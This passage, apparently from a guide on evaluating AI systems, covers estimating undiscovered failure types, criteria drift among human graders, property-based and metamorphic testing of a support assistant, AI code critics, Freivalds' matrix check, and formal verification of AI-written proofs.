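To see why, we can remove one of the 60 failures at random and treat it as the next one to arrive. It would look new only if it were the only member of its category, as six of the 60 are.

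If each further failure has a 10% chance of being a new kind, the team can expect to read about ten more before finding one. One conversation in five is a failure, so the team would have to read about 50 conversations, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. The team can decide whether a new category is worth that much time. Finding one will take longer as the single-member categories gain more members.

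The estimate assumes that the failures are independent random draws from the same distribution as the next one, so the team must calculate it from the random set alone and start again if the assistant or its traffic changes. It also assumes that readers recognise the failures and apply the categories consistently. Splitting the same 60 failures into finer categories will leave more categories with a single member, which raises the estimate. The 10% figure is also rough because it is based on only six such categories. The estimate does not take into account how serious a new kind of failure would be.

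Rare categories of failure can go unseen until a reader has sampled many cases. Among the 3,211 failed debates in Pitre and colleagues' data, persistence with a wrong framing occurred in 1,993, but dogmatic refusal to revise an answer occurred in only five. A random sample of 100 would have about a 15% chance of including any of those five. Broad categories stabilized quickly in their study, while the finest ones needed much larger samples.

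Once the categories look complete, the team can freeze them and test them on new failures. Wang and colleagues did this with 23 incidents that their original search had missed, and all 23 fitted the existing categories. They concluded that the list was saturated, but by the rule of three, about one incident in eight could still be of a new kind. In a more demanding check, Pitre and colleagues asked people who had not seen the categories to describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates. The researchers could match 93.4% of the errors to one of their detailed labels.

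### Criteria that shift during reading

For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade the output of a language model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and saw two forms of it. Some participants added criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns.

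Later work supports the finding, although the samples are small. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 practitioners, who also discovered their criteria gradually while reading a model's scores. One asked whether the criteria would ever be exhaustive. Shankar worked on both this study and the earlier one, so they are not fully independent. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) merged several criteria into a few intuitive judgements and still disagreed after the researchers simplified the task.

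Readers who notice a new kind of failure should add it to the criteria, so some drift is acceptable. But labels from Monday and Friday may then follow different rules. To correct for this, the team should record which version of a rule produced each label, recheck every conversation that a change could affect, and freeze the rules before counting anything. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, so the freeze lasts for one round of measurement, after which the team can revise the rules again.

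A different worry is that the participants loosened the standard from "all" to "most" after seeing what the model produced. That may be sensible for tweets, but if the support team relaxed its refund rule because the assistant kept breaking it, the failure rate would fall without any improvement for customers. Any change that turns failures into passes should therefore need approval from whoever owns the refund policy.

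Judgement can also vary when the written criteria stay the same. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average score rose by 0.44 points out of ten, which was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a general drift is weak. But individual ratings varied so much that one person's score had to change by more than 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded noise. Rating an idea is more subjective than checking a refund date, but the support team can still use the study's remedy and mix a few previously labelled conversations into each new batch. If a reader labels them differently the second time, the reader's standard has changed or was never consistent.

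### Striking examples and patterns found by luck

People remember and pass on the conversations that shocked them. Twelve of the 18 *Zeno* participants worked in teams where customer service staff forwarded complaints to the engineers. Anthropic warns that user feedback is self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Suppose three of the 300 random conversations, or 1%, contain a rude reply. Staff then add 50 conversations that customers complained about, 20 of which also contain one. If the team pools the two sets, the rate of rudeness appears to be 23 in 350, or 6.6%.

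The complaints are still useful because they may reveal a category that the random set missed. The team should record where each conversation came from and calculate frequencies from the random set only. Similarly, Wang and colleagues, whose incidents came from public databases, publish the count for each category but do not treat it as an estimate of how common that failure is in use.

Random conversations can mislead too, if the team tests an idea on the same conversations that suggested it. Suppose the readers notice that six of the 12 conversations about gift orders failed, against one in five overall. If gifts made no difference, six or more failures in 12 would occur only 2% of the time. But the readers would also have noticed a run of failures among conversations about vouchers, weekend orders or customers in Wales. With 40 such groups of 12, each failing independently at the ordinary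 rate, the chance that at least one would look this bad is 54%.

The team can apply Tukey's remedy by writing down "the assistant fails more often on gift orders" and then taking a fresh random sample of 100 conversations about gifts. If about 20 of them fail, the original pattern was probably luck, but if about 50 fail, gift orders are a real problem.

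## Checking properties when the right answer is unknown

Testing the suspicion about gift orders would take the team five hours, because a person would have to judge each of the 100 fresh conversations. To check many more, the team would need a program that can tell good replies from bad ones, and often nobody knows how to write one.

Software engineers call the difficulty of testing a program without knowing the right answer the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described it in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs, which either have no oracle or have outputs that are too difficult to work out independently in practice. The lecture slides *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, from Machine Learning in Production, give the example of a function that finds the prime factors of 15,485,863. A tester can run it on that number and a million others, but the extra runs don't help if the tester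 doesn't already know the factors.

When a system factors a number into primes, a computer can quickly check that the factors multiply to the original number without knowing the right answer. This is an example of a property, a condition that a program can check and that every correct output must meet. Incorrect outputs may meet it too. A function that returned every number unchanged would pass the multiplication check, so the tester should also check that each factor is prime. Any output that passes both checks is correct, but for most tasks given to learned systems, nobody can write a set of properties that rules out every incorrect output.

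### Kinds of property

Many properties concern a single output. For example, the assistant should never offer a refund larger than the price paid or quote someone else's order number. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used such a check to find a fault in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. One of its functions draws random numbers from a distribution that has no negative values, but rounding errors sometimes made it return a negative number. A program can also use properties to accept or reject an output that is too long for a person to read.

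In metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, the tester compares the outputs for related inputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives squaring as a simple example. A tester may not know the square of 3,847, but −3,847 must have the same one. In general, a metamorphic relation between two inputs has the form

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

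where f is the system. If the inputs are related as R_i describes, the outputs must be related as R_o describes. For the assistant, R_i might be "the two messages differ only in the customer's name" and R_o "the refund decisions are the same". As Terragni stresses, someone writes the relation once, and a program can then apply it to millions of messages without a single human label.

Differential testing compares independent systems that should agree. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the database program PostgreSQL. One PostgreSQL function returns the nth value in a range of rows, and another lists every value in the range, so the nth item on the list should match. In one case with tied rows, the first function returned nothing although the list contained a value. The support team could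 similarly compare the assistant's decisions with those of a short program that reads the order record and applies the 30-day rule. If nobody can write such a program, the team can use a second language model instead, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to voting among separately written programs. A disagreement also doesn't show which system is wrong.

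CheckList, a method for testing language systems that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, combines ordinary tests with comparisons between related inputs. The tester lists capabilities the system should have, such as understanding negation, and writes tests for each. Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers, and a template can produce them in bulk. For a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" yields "I didn't enjoy the flight", which the program should label negative. Invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as a different place name. Directional tests make a change that should move the output in only one direction, if at all. For example, moving a delivery date further into the past should never turn a refused refund into an approved one. According to Machine Learning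 in Production, capabilities are partial specifications that need not always hold, so a tester would report the share of cases that fail rather than a single pass or fail.

### Property-based testing step by step

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a faulty sorting function that takes the first number in a list, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and drops any duplicates of it.

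The tester first writes the property, which here is that the output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The tester then writes a generator, which is code that produces random inputs, in this case lists of whole numbers. Hypothesis draws 100 lists by default, runs the function on each and checks the property.

Suppose the check fails on the list 7, −3, 12, 7, 0, for which the function returns −3, 0, 7, 12. Hypothesis then shrinks the failing case by trying to remove numbers or replace them with simpler ones. It keeps a change if the check still fails, and stops when it can't simplify the list further. It will probably end with 0, 0, for which the function returns a single 0, so a programmer can see that the fault involves repeated numbers.

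Tests can easily miss a sorting function that drops repeated numbers. Naziri and colleagues point out that a function that drops elements would pass a test that only checks whether the output is in order. The way the test lists are generated matters just as much, because the fault appears only when a list contains a repeat. If each list held ten numbers drawn at random from a million possible values, only about one list in 22,000 would contain a repeat, and all 100 test runs would almost certainly pass.

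For the assistant, the generator would build refund requests out of parts such as an item, a price, a payment method and a delivery date. It should draw many dates close to the 30-day limit, because errors often occur at the boundaries of a rule. It can also make rare combinations common. Gift orders paid for partly by voucher and sent abroad make up one live conversation in 8,000, but a generator that gives each of these three features an even chance will combine them in one request out of eight. Some generators also steer towards inputs that seem likely to fail. With either kind of generator, the share of generated requests that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

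### When the same input gets different answers

Unlike a sorting function, the assistant may give different outputs for the same input, approving a refund on one run and refusing it on the next. One violation still shows that the assistant has broken an absolute rule, such as never disclosing another customer's address, even if nobody can reproduce it. But the team needs to run each input several times, because a single run has a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 5% of runs.

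Shrinking also takes repeated runs. Suppose a long message leads to a wrong promise in 30% of runs. If the tool deletes one irrelevant sentence and tries once, the fault won't appear 70% of the time, and the tool will wrongly treat the sentence as necessary. With ten runs, the chance of this falls to 0.7^10, or about 3%.

Metamorphic tests are hard to interpret because a changed decision may be due to the altered input or to ordinary variation between runs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that many studies run each test only once or a few times, and recommends repeated runs and significance tests. Turning off random word choice does not remove all variation, because outputs can still depend on how the server groups requests (*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, 2026).

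### Does the date format change decisions?

Suppose the team takes 2,000 past refund requests and rewrites dates like "3 April 2026" as "2026-04-03". The decision to approve or refuse should stay the same, but it changes for 46 requests. To measure ordinary variation, the team runs the original requests a second time, and 31 decisions change. The team then has to find out whether the 15 extra changes could be due to chance.

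If the two counts came from separate sets of requests, the difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(46 + 31), or 17. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least 15 about one time in twelve. But the team compared both new runs with the same first run of the same requests, so it can use a more sensitive test. Suppose the results for individual requests are as follows.

| | Same decision after reformatting | Changed after reformatting | Total |
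|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision on rerun | 1,938 | 31 | 1,969 |
| Changed on rerun | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Total | 1,954 | 46 | 2,000 |

Only the 47 requests that changed in exactly one of the comparisons help to separate the two explanations. The 1,938 that never changed and the 15 that changed both times do not. If the date format made no difference, the reformatted run would simply be another rerun, and each of the 47 would be equally likely to have changed in either comparison. A split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 would then happen about 4% of the time, as it would in 47 tosses of a fair coin.

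This is McNemar's test. As *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* points out, it treats each outcome as fixed, so it does not measure how much a repeated run would differ. Here, the plain rerun measures that. The test also assumes that the 2,000 requests are independent. If a generator had made them by varying 40 templates, one badly handled template could account for most of the 31.

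The result is moderate evidence that the format matters. The 95% margin is about 1.96 × √47, or 13, so the true excess could be from 2 to 28 changes in 2,000 requests. If this edit stood out among a dozen tested, the evidence would be weaker, as it was for the gift orders. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and a result with a 4% probability of arising by chance would not meet the stricter threshold. The team can easily run more requests, since nobody has to read them. With 10,000 requests and the same rates, the split would be about 155 to 80, which would almost never happen by chance.

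The count of 46 includes changes in both directions. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar test on 677 pairs of maths problems, where the variant changes the names or rewrites "$5" as "5 dollars". The right answers were known, so the test counted a change only if the model solved the original and failed the variant. The support team doesn't know which of the two decisions is right, and a change may correct an error. It can at least check whether most of the changes turn approvals into refusals.

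### Sensitivity to dates or to any edit

The assistant may react to dates in particular or to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 919 medical questions. It changed its answer in 14.9% of them when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not evidence of gender bias.

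Comparing with a rerun would not have prevented this mistake. In a separate experiment on medical triage, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14, the edit changed the outputs more than rerunning did, but in 12 of those the effect could not be distinguished from that of an ordinary rewording. The rewording has to change about as much text as the edit, because larger rewordings change more answers. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the rewording grew from 5% to 60% of the text. The triage experiment used only 100 cases, and some rewordings may have slightly altered the meaning, which would make a real gender effect harder to detect.

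The right comparison for the support team depends on the question. If the rule is that the date format must not affect decisions, the assistant breaks it when reformatting the date changes more decisions than rerunning the unchanged messages does, by more than chance would explain. Before spending a week on how the assistant handles dates, the team should also check whether an equally small edit elsewhere in the message changes just as many decisions.

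Such changes are concentrated in borderline cases. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reworded statements neutrally and had models classify them again. Claude Opus reversed its label for 33% of borderline statements and 5% of clear ones, while GPT-4o reversed its label for 44% and 7%, respectively. If few of the 2,000 refund requests are close to the 30-day limit, a low rate of changes mostly shows that the requests were easy.

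### Metamorphic tests of language models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran 561,267 tests on three models that are now old, including GPT-4, using tasks such as answering questions about a passage. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, but the rate ranged from almost zero to 80% depending on the relation.

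The researchers then checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They sampled equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, however many violations each had produced, so multiplying 62% by the overall share of tests with violations, which gives 11%, is not a valid estimate of how often the models were at fault.

The most common cause of false alarms was an altered input that no longer had the intended meaning. Under one relation, a spelling mistake should not change the answer, but the program turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Other false alarms arose when the comparison program treated two acceptable answers as different, such as "son" and "successor" for the relationship between Charles II and Charles I. The team's date test could also change an input's meaning. If it rewrote "3 April" as "03/04", an American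 would read the date as 4 March, and a changed decision might be correct.

Repeating a test doesn't remove such false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 violations nine more times. Of those caused by a badly altered input, 46% occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of those caused by real faults. Overall, 62% of violations occurred in at least six of the ten runs, and the team concluded that random variation was not a major concern. That seems too confident, because the other 38% occurred in five runs or fewer. The team also reran only tests that had failed, so the results don't show how many passing tests would fail on a second try.

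A better remedy is to filter the altered inputs before using them. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that uses a language model to check whether the original and altered sentences imply each other. It checks both directions because an altered sentence that has lost an important detail still follows from the original. The filter also rejects altered sentences that read much less naturally than the original, since a failure on garbled text may reveal little about normal use.

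### Properties written by language models

Thinking of good properties takes time and knowledge of the subject, so researchers have tried having language models write them. *LLM-based Property-based Test Generation for Guardrailing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Etemadi, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) describes ChekProp, a tool that drafts properties from a program's code, documentation and existing tests. The researchers tried it on nine small programs that control devices such as heaters and robots. ChekProp produced 25 properties, which covered 18 of the 19 that people had written. Of the other seven, three were useful additions and four were not worth testing. Only 47% of the tests would run after minor edits. These results are preliminary, and the researchers themselves wrote the properties used for comparison for seven of the nine programs.

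The count of 18 also relies on lenient matching. For a room heating system, the human-written properties forbid heating above 23°C and cooling below 21°C. Etemadi and colleagues treat these as equivalent to ChekProp's properties, which require the heater to be on below 21°C and the cooler to be on above 23°C. But if the room were at 24°C, a system that ran the heater and cooler together would satisfy both of ChekProp's properties and violate the human-written rule against heating above 23°C.

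Maaz and colleagues worked on a larger scale, using an agent that read the code of 100 Python packages, wrote properties, ran the tests and reviewed its own failures before reporting any. It produced 984 bug reports at $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of the 80% that a language model had scored highest, and judged 56% of those 50 to be valid. With a sample this small, the false alarm rate among the higher-scoring reports could be anywhere from 30% to 58%, and the rate for all 984 is probably higher. The two reviewers' initial agreement was low (kappa 0.31), so it was often unclear what counted as a bug. One report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter but sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar.

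Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. Two of them classified 30 random test failures and found that only nine were real faults. For a simpler tool that never runs its own tests, four out of 30 were real. These rates are lower than the 56% partly because they cover all the distinct failures, including any the agent might have dismissed on review. A language model and the researchers then sifted the failures from a longer search and sent 180 reports to the programs' maintainers. The maintainers have confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet responded to the rest. Of the 180 reports, 156 were of wrong results rather than crashes or hangs, so a test that looked only for crashes would have missed them.

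False alarm rates don't show how many faults a set of properties misses. To measure that, Jing and colleagues planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries, choosing faults that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. The best model wrote tests that exposed 83.4% of them. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, exposed 81.2% when told to use Hypothesis and test the documented behaviour thoroughly, but 39.3% when asked only for a test that fails, because it tended to stop after exposing one fault. All the planted faults were of a kind that property-based tests can find, so such tests would probably expose a smaller share of faults in general.

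The support team could have a model draft properties from its refund policy, which serves as the documentation. The policy's owner should then read each property, because a model that gets the policy wrong will write a test for the wrong rule.

### How a faulty system can pass

An assistant that refused every refund would pass every test that changes names or date formats. It would also pass the directional test on delivery dates, because its decision would never move in the wrong direction. Consistent errors are common in practice. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, the answer to the original input was wrong about 37% of the time. Nearly three quarters of the tests with a wrong original answer still passed, often because the answer to the altered input was wrong in the same way. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) reports that two models performed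 about equally well before and after harmless changes to the code they were judging, and that several difficult cases stayed difficult.

A correct system must satisfy every correctly written property, so a real violation shows a fault, but passing shows only that the tests found none of the faults they could detect. If 2,000 independent pairs of requests produce no violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the violation rate, but only for the kinds of request that the generator produces. The team would need a proof to establish a property for every input.

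Mistakes in the property can also hide failures. If a program detects refund promises by searching for the word "refund", it will miss a reply that promises to "send your money back". Other properties are hard to check because the output doesn't reveal the relevant behaviour. Naziri and colleagues found this with a job scheduler whose output doesn't show how it interpreted a line of its settings. The team would have the same difficulty checking that the assistant consults the order record before answering, unless the logs include each lookup.

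Narrow generators accounted for most of the missed faults that Jing and colleagues examined in tests written with Hypothesis. In 31% of cases, the model's test discarded exactly the inputs that would have triggered the fault, and in another 31% the generator's range did not include them. The PostgreSQL test also skips any query that the server rejects, so it can't detect a server that wrongly rejects valid queries. The team's date test would have a similar gap if it dropped requests that the assistant answered with a question instead of a decision. Reformatting the dates might cause many more of those questions, and the count of 46 would not include them.

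## Checking single outputs too long to read

The date-format test needed thousands of requests but only one short decision from each. In other uses of a learned system, a single request produces an output that would take days to read, such as a program, a long proof, a research report or the record of everything an agent did in a day. Property-based tests can still catch some faults in a generated program. But someone has to decide whether to accept a particular output, and the failure rate for similar outputs isn't enough to decide that.

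Suppose the support team asks a coding agent to rewrite the program that pays refunds, and the agent returns 4,000 lines. If each line independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a serious fault, the program would have a 33% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer could spend several days reading all of it and still miss a fault.

### How many errors people find

Researchers measure this by planting errors and counting how many people catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result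 at four or five out of five.

In one task, the code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants made at least one check that the study did not require in 65 of the 71 cases, but a check aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence of the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed it in two other cases through less targeted checking. About half of the attempts therefore went wrong because participants did not think of the right check.

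The 39% depends heavily on which defects and participants were in the study. Participants fixed one defect 75% of the time and another only 8%. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, and the six beginners fixed 17%. The functions were also short, and one participant admitted to checking less because little was at stake. People did better in *ELABORATION (2025)*, where they found 71% of the bugs in AI-written solutions to programming contest problems, and 81% of what they flagged were real bugs.

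Records of an agent's actions are also hard to check, because each step can look sensible even when one small assumption makes the result wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

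The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it, against 35 of 48 with the old display, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The new interface put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence.

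### Adding an AI critic

An AI critic is a model that reads an output and lists its faults. OpenAI built an early one, CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They spent about 50 minutes on a typical example but caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and also fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software.

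The critic also reported many bugs that did not exist. When contractors edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT flagged a problem, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding faults.

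OpenAI now runs a successor on every proposed change to the company's code. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. Developers can only react to comments they receive, so the figure does not measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. According to the transcript of the talk of the same title, a model told to list every possible issue finds more real bugs but raises more false alarms than one told to report only serious issues.

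Recent critics still miss many errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the labels marked 55 as wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three levels of effort and could run the code. The best of the nine combinations of model and effort level accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Across all nine, the models rejected wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). Some of the stricter tests may have been unfair, which would make the models look worse than they are.

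Several different critics catch more errors than one, but they can all miss the same ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Rerunning the same model added nothing. If the eleven had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 together, so they tended to miss the same ones. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported every measure the researchers had taken. Litvak did not count false alarms or test human reviewers, and a language model did most of the scoring.

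Some AI checkers raise few false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that an AI checker had flagged in AI-written proofs. That count doesn't include any errors the checker missed.

People also tend to follow an AI adviser when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. Seeing the model's suggestions made people much more accurate on the 46 that the model got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong. A reviewer of the refund program should therefore write down their own concerns before opening the critic's list.

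### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

For some outputs, a quick calculation exposes almost any error. The classic example is the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers). If A and B each have n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, which is a trillion when n is 10,000. Suppose a system returns a table C as the product AB. At that size, C has 100 million entries, and if one were wrong, a checker who recalculated a random thousand would have a one-in-100,000 chance of finding it.

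The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a far better check in the 1970s:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two results are the same, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n². A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has some entry d that is not zero, say in row i and column j. The i-th number in Dr is then

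d · r_j + s,

where s depends only on the other coin tosses. This number is s if r_j is 0 and s + d if r_j is 1. Since d is not zero, these cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely values of r_j exposes the error. The check therefore accepts a wrong product with a probability of at most one half.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system returns 51 instead of 50.

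| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Repeating the check 20 times with fresh tosses lowers the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For the large matrices, the 20 checks take six billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

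Freivalds' bound relies only on the randomness of the checker's coin tosses, so unlike the rule of three, it doesn't need a random sample from the usage distribution. It holds whether C came from a learned system, a faulty program or an opponent, provided the tosses were unpredictable when C was produced. The check requires exact arithmetic, because rounding can make a correct product fail the check.

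### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable led mathematicians to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. A determinant calculated from the map's derivatives measures how the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A map that sends two points to the same place can't be undone, so a counterexample needs only a polynomial map with a constant, non-zero determinant and two such points.

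Terence Tao gives the formula on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It has three variables and takes up three lines. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, and it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm the second part by hand. For example, the third coordinate of the output is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃,

which at the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as it should. The determinant takes more work, but a computer algebra program can expand it in a moment. Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification", although he thinks a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the formula.

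A reader can check the counterexample by computing the determinant directly, without trusting the model's reasoning or Tao's commentary. Tao writes that 1,299 equations must hold for the determinant to be constant, but his own formula gives 1,329. This error does not affect the counterexample.

### Proofs that a program can check

Most theorems have no such short evidence, and their proofs can run to hundreds of pages. AI-written proofs are often wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results. Mathematicians refereed these proofs and found flaws in 13, even though the researchers had excluded the system that made the most errors.

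Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle check proofs by computer. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, with the proof broken into small steps. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a permitted rule, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check is the same however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. The reader still has to trust the kernel and read the theorem, but doesn't have to read the proof. The reader should also use the assistant to list the assumptions the proof relies on, because Lean gives only a warning when the author has left a gap marked "sorry".

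Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the Jacobian counterexample in Isabelle on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*), and others published checks in Lean the same day. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes an imaginary AI system that writes 100 papers a day, one of them wrong, and argues that a system that writes ten papers a year with formally verified proofs would be better. With the first system, a mathematician would have to spend every day reading correct papers and might still miss the flawed one. The numbers are invented, but the argument is sound wherever later work builds on earlier results.

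A coding agent can deliver a program in the same way, together with a theorem about it and a proof. At its simplest, the refund program might be

refund(price, days) = price if days ≤ 30, and 0 otherwise.

The theorem could state that for every price of at least zero and every number of days, the refund is at most the price, and it is zero if more than 30 days have passed. The proof covers every possible order by treating the two branches separately. If days ≤ 30, the refund equals the price, so the first part holds and the second part does not apply. Otherwise, the refund is zero, so both parts hold.

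A proof for 4,000 lines of code would be far longer, but the agent writes it and the kernel checks it, so the team needs to read only the theorem. The proof is about the finished program, which is ordinary code. Proving something about the learned system that wrote the program is much harder. The proof also doesn't cover anything outside the code, such as a delivery date that someone entered wrongly.

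### Outside checks on fluent mathematics

Many results fall between these cases because a computer can check some parts but others exist only as prose. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes two months of work with Claude on results of this kind. The model supplied the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, whose training was a single university calculus course, ran the computations and looked for errors. He found that the model failed by producing "fluent, plausible, incorrect output", so a subtly wrong step looked just like a right one.

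Padhi's main rule was to test each result against a number someone had already established by other means. Checking one step against the previous step was not enough, since both could rest on the same mistake. In one case, the model had built a chain of five steps, each consistent with the one before. A 20-line script then compared the end of the chain with seven known values, and all seven matched. He also tried every new tool on a solved problem first, which exposed a library routine that failed on its own documented examples and a wrong sign that had spoiled two days of results.

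One answer was a whole number with 8,367 digits. The program found its remainders on division by more than a thousand primes and reconstructed the number from those. Padhi then calculated remainders for new primes and compared them with those of the reconstructed number. This works much like Freivalds' check, because a wrongly reconstructed number would almost certainly fail. It would not reveal a wrong formula, because the new remainders come from the same formula. To test the formula, he used it to recalculate a smaller case whose answer another mathematician had published.

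Padhi lists the project's errors and says he found every one by comparison with a known quantity and none by inspection. One pattern held for five consecutive values and failed at the sixth. The list is one person's account and cannot include errors nobody has found, but it is consistent with the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where success usually depended on devising a test that would expose the fault.

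### Checking a share of a report's claims

A research report usually comes with no proof or known values to check it against, but a reader can split it into separate claims and check some of them. The sentence "Complaints rose 12% in March because the courier changed its tracking page" contains at least three claims: that complaints rose 12% in March, that the courier changed the page, and that the change caused the rise. The reader numbers the claims, has a program pick some at random, opens the source for each and records whether it supports the claim. In the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people similarly rated the accuracy of AI-written text one sentence at a time.

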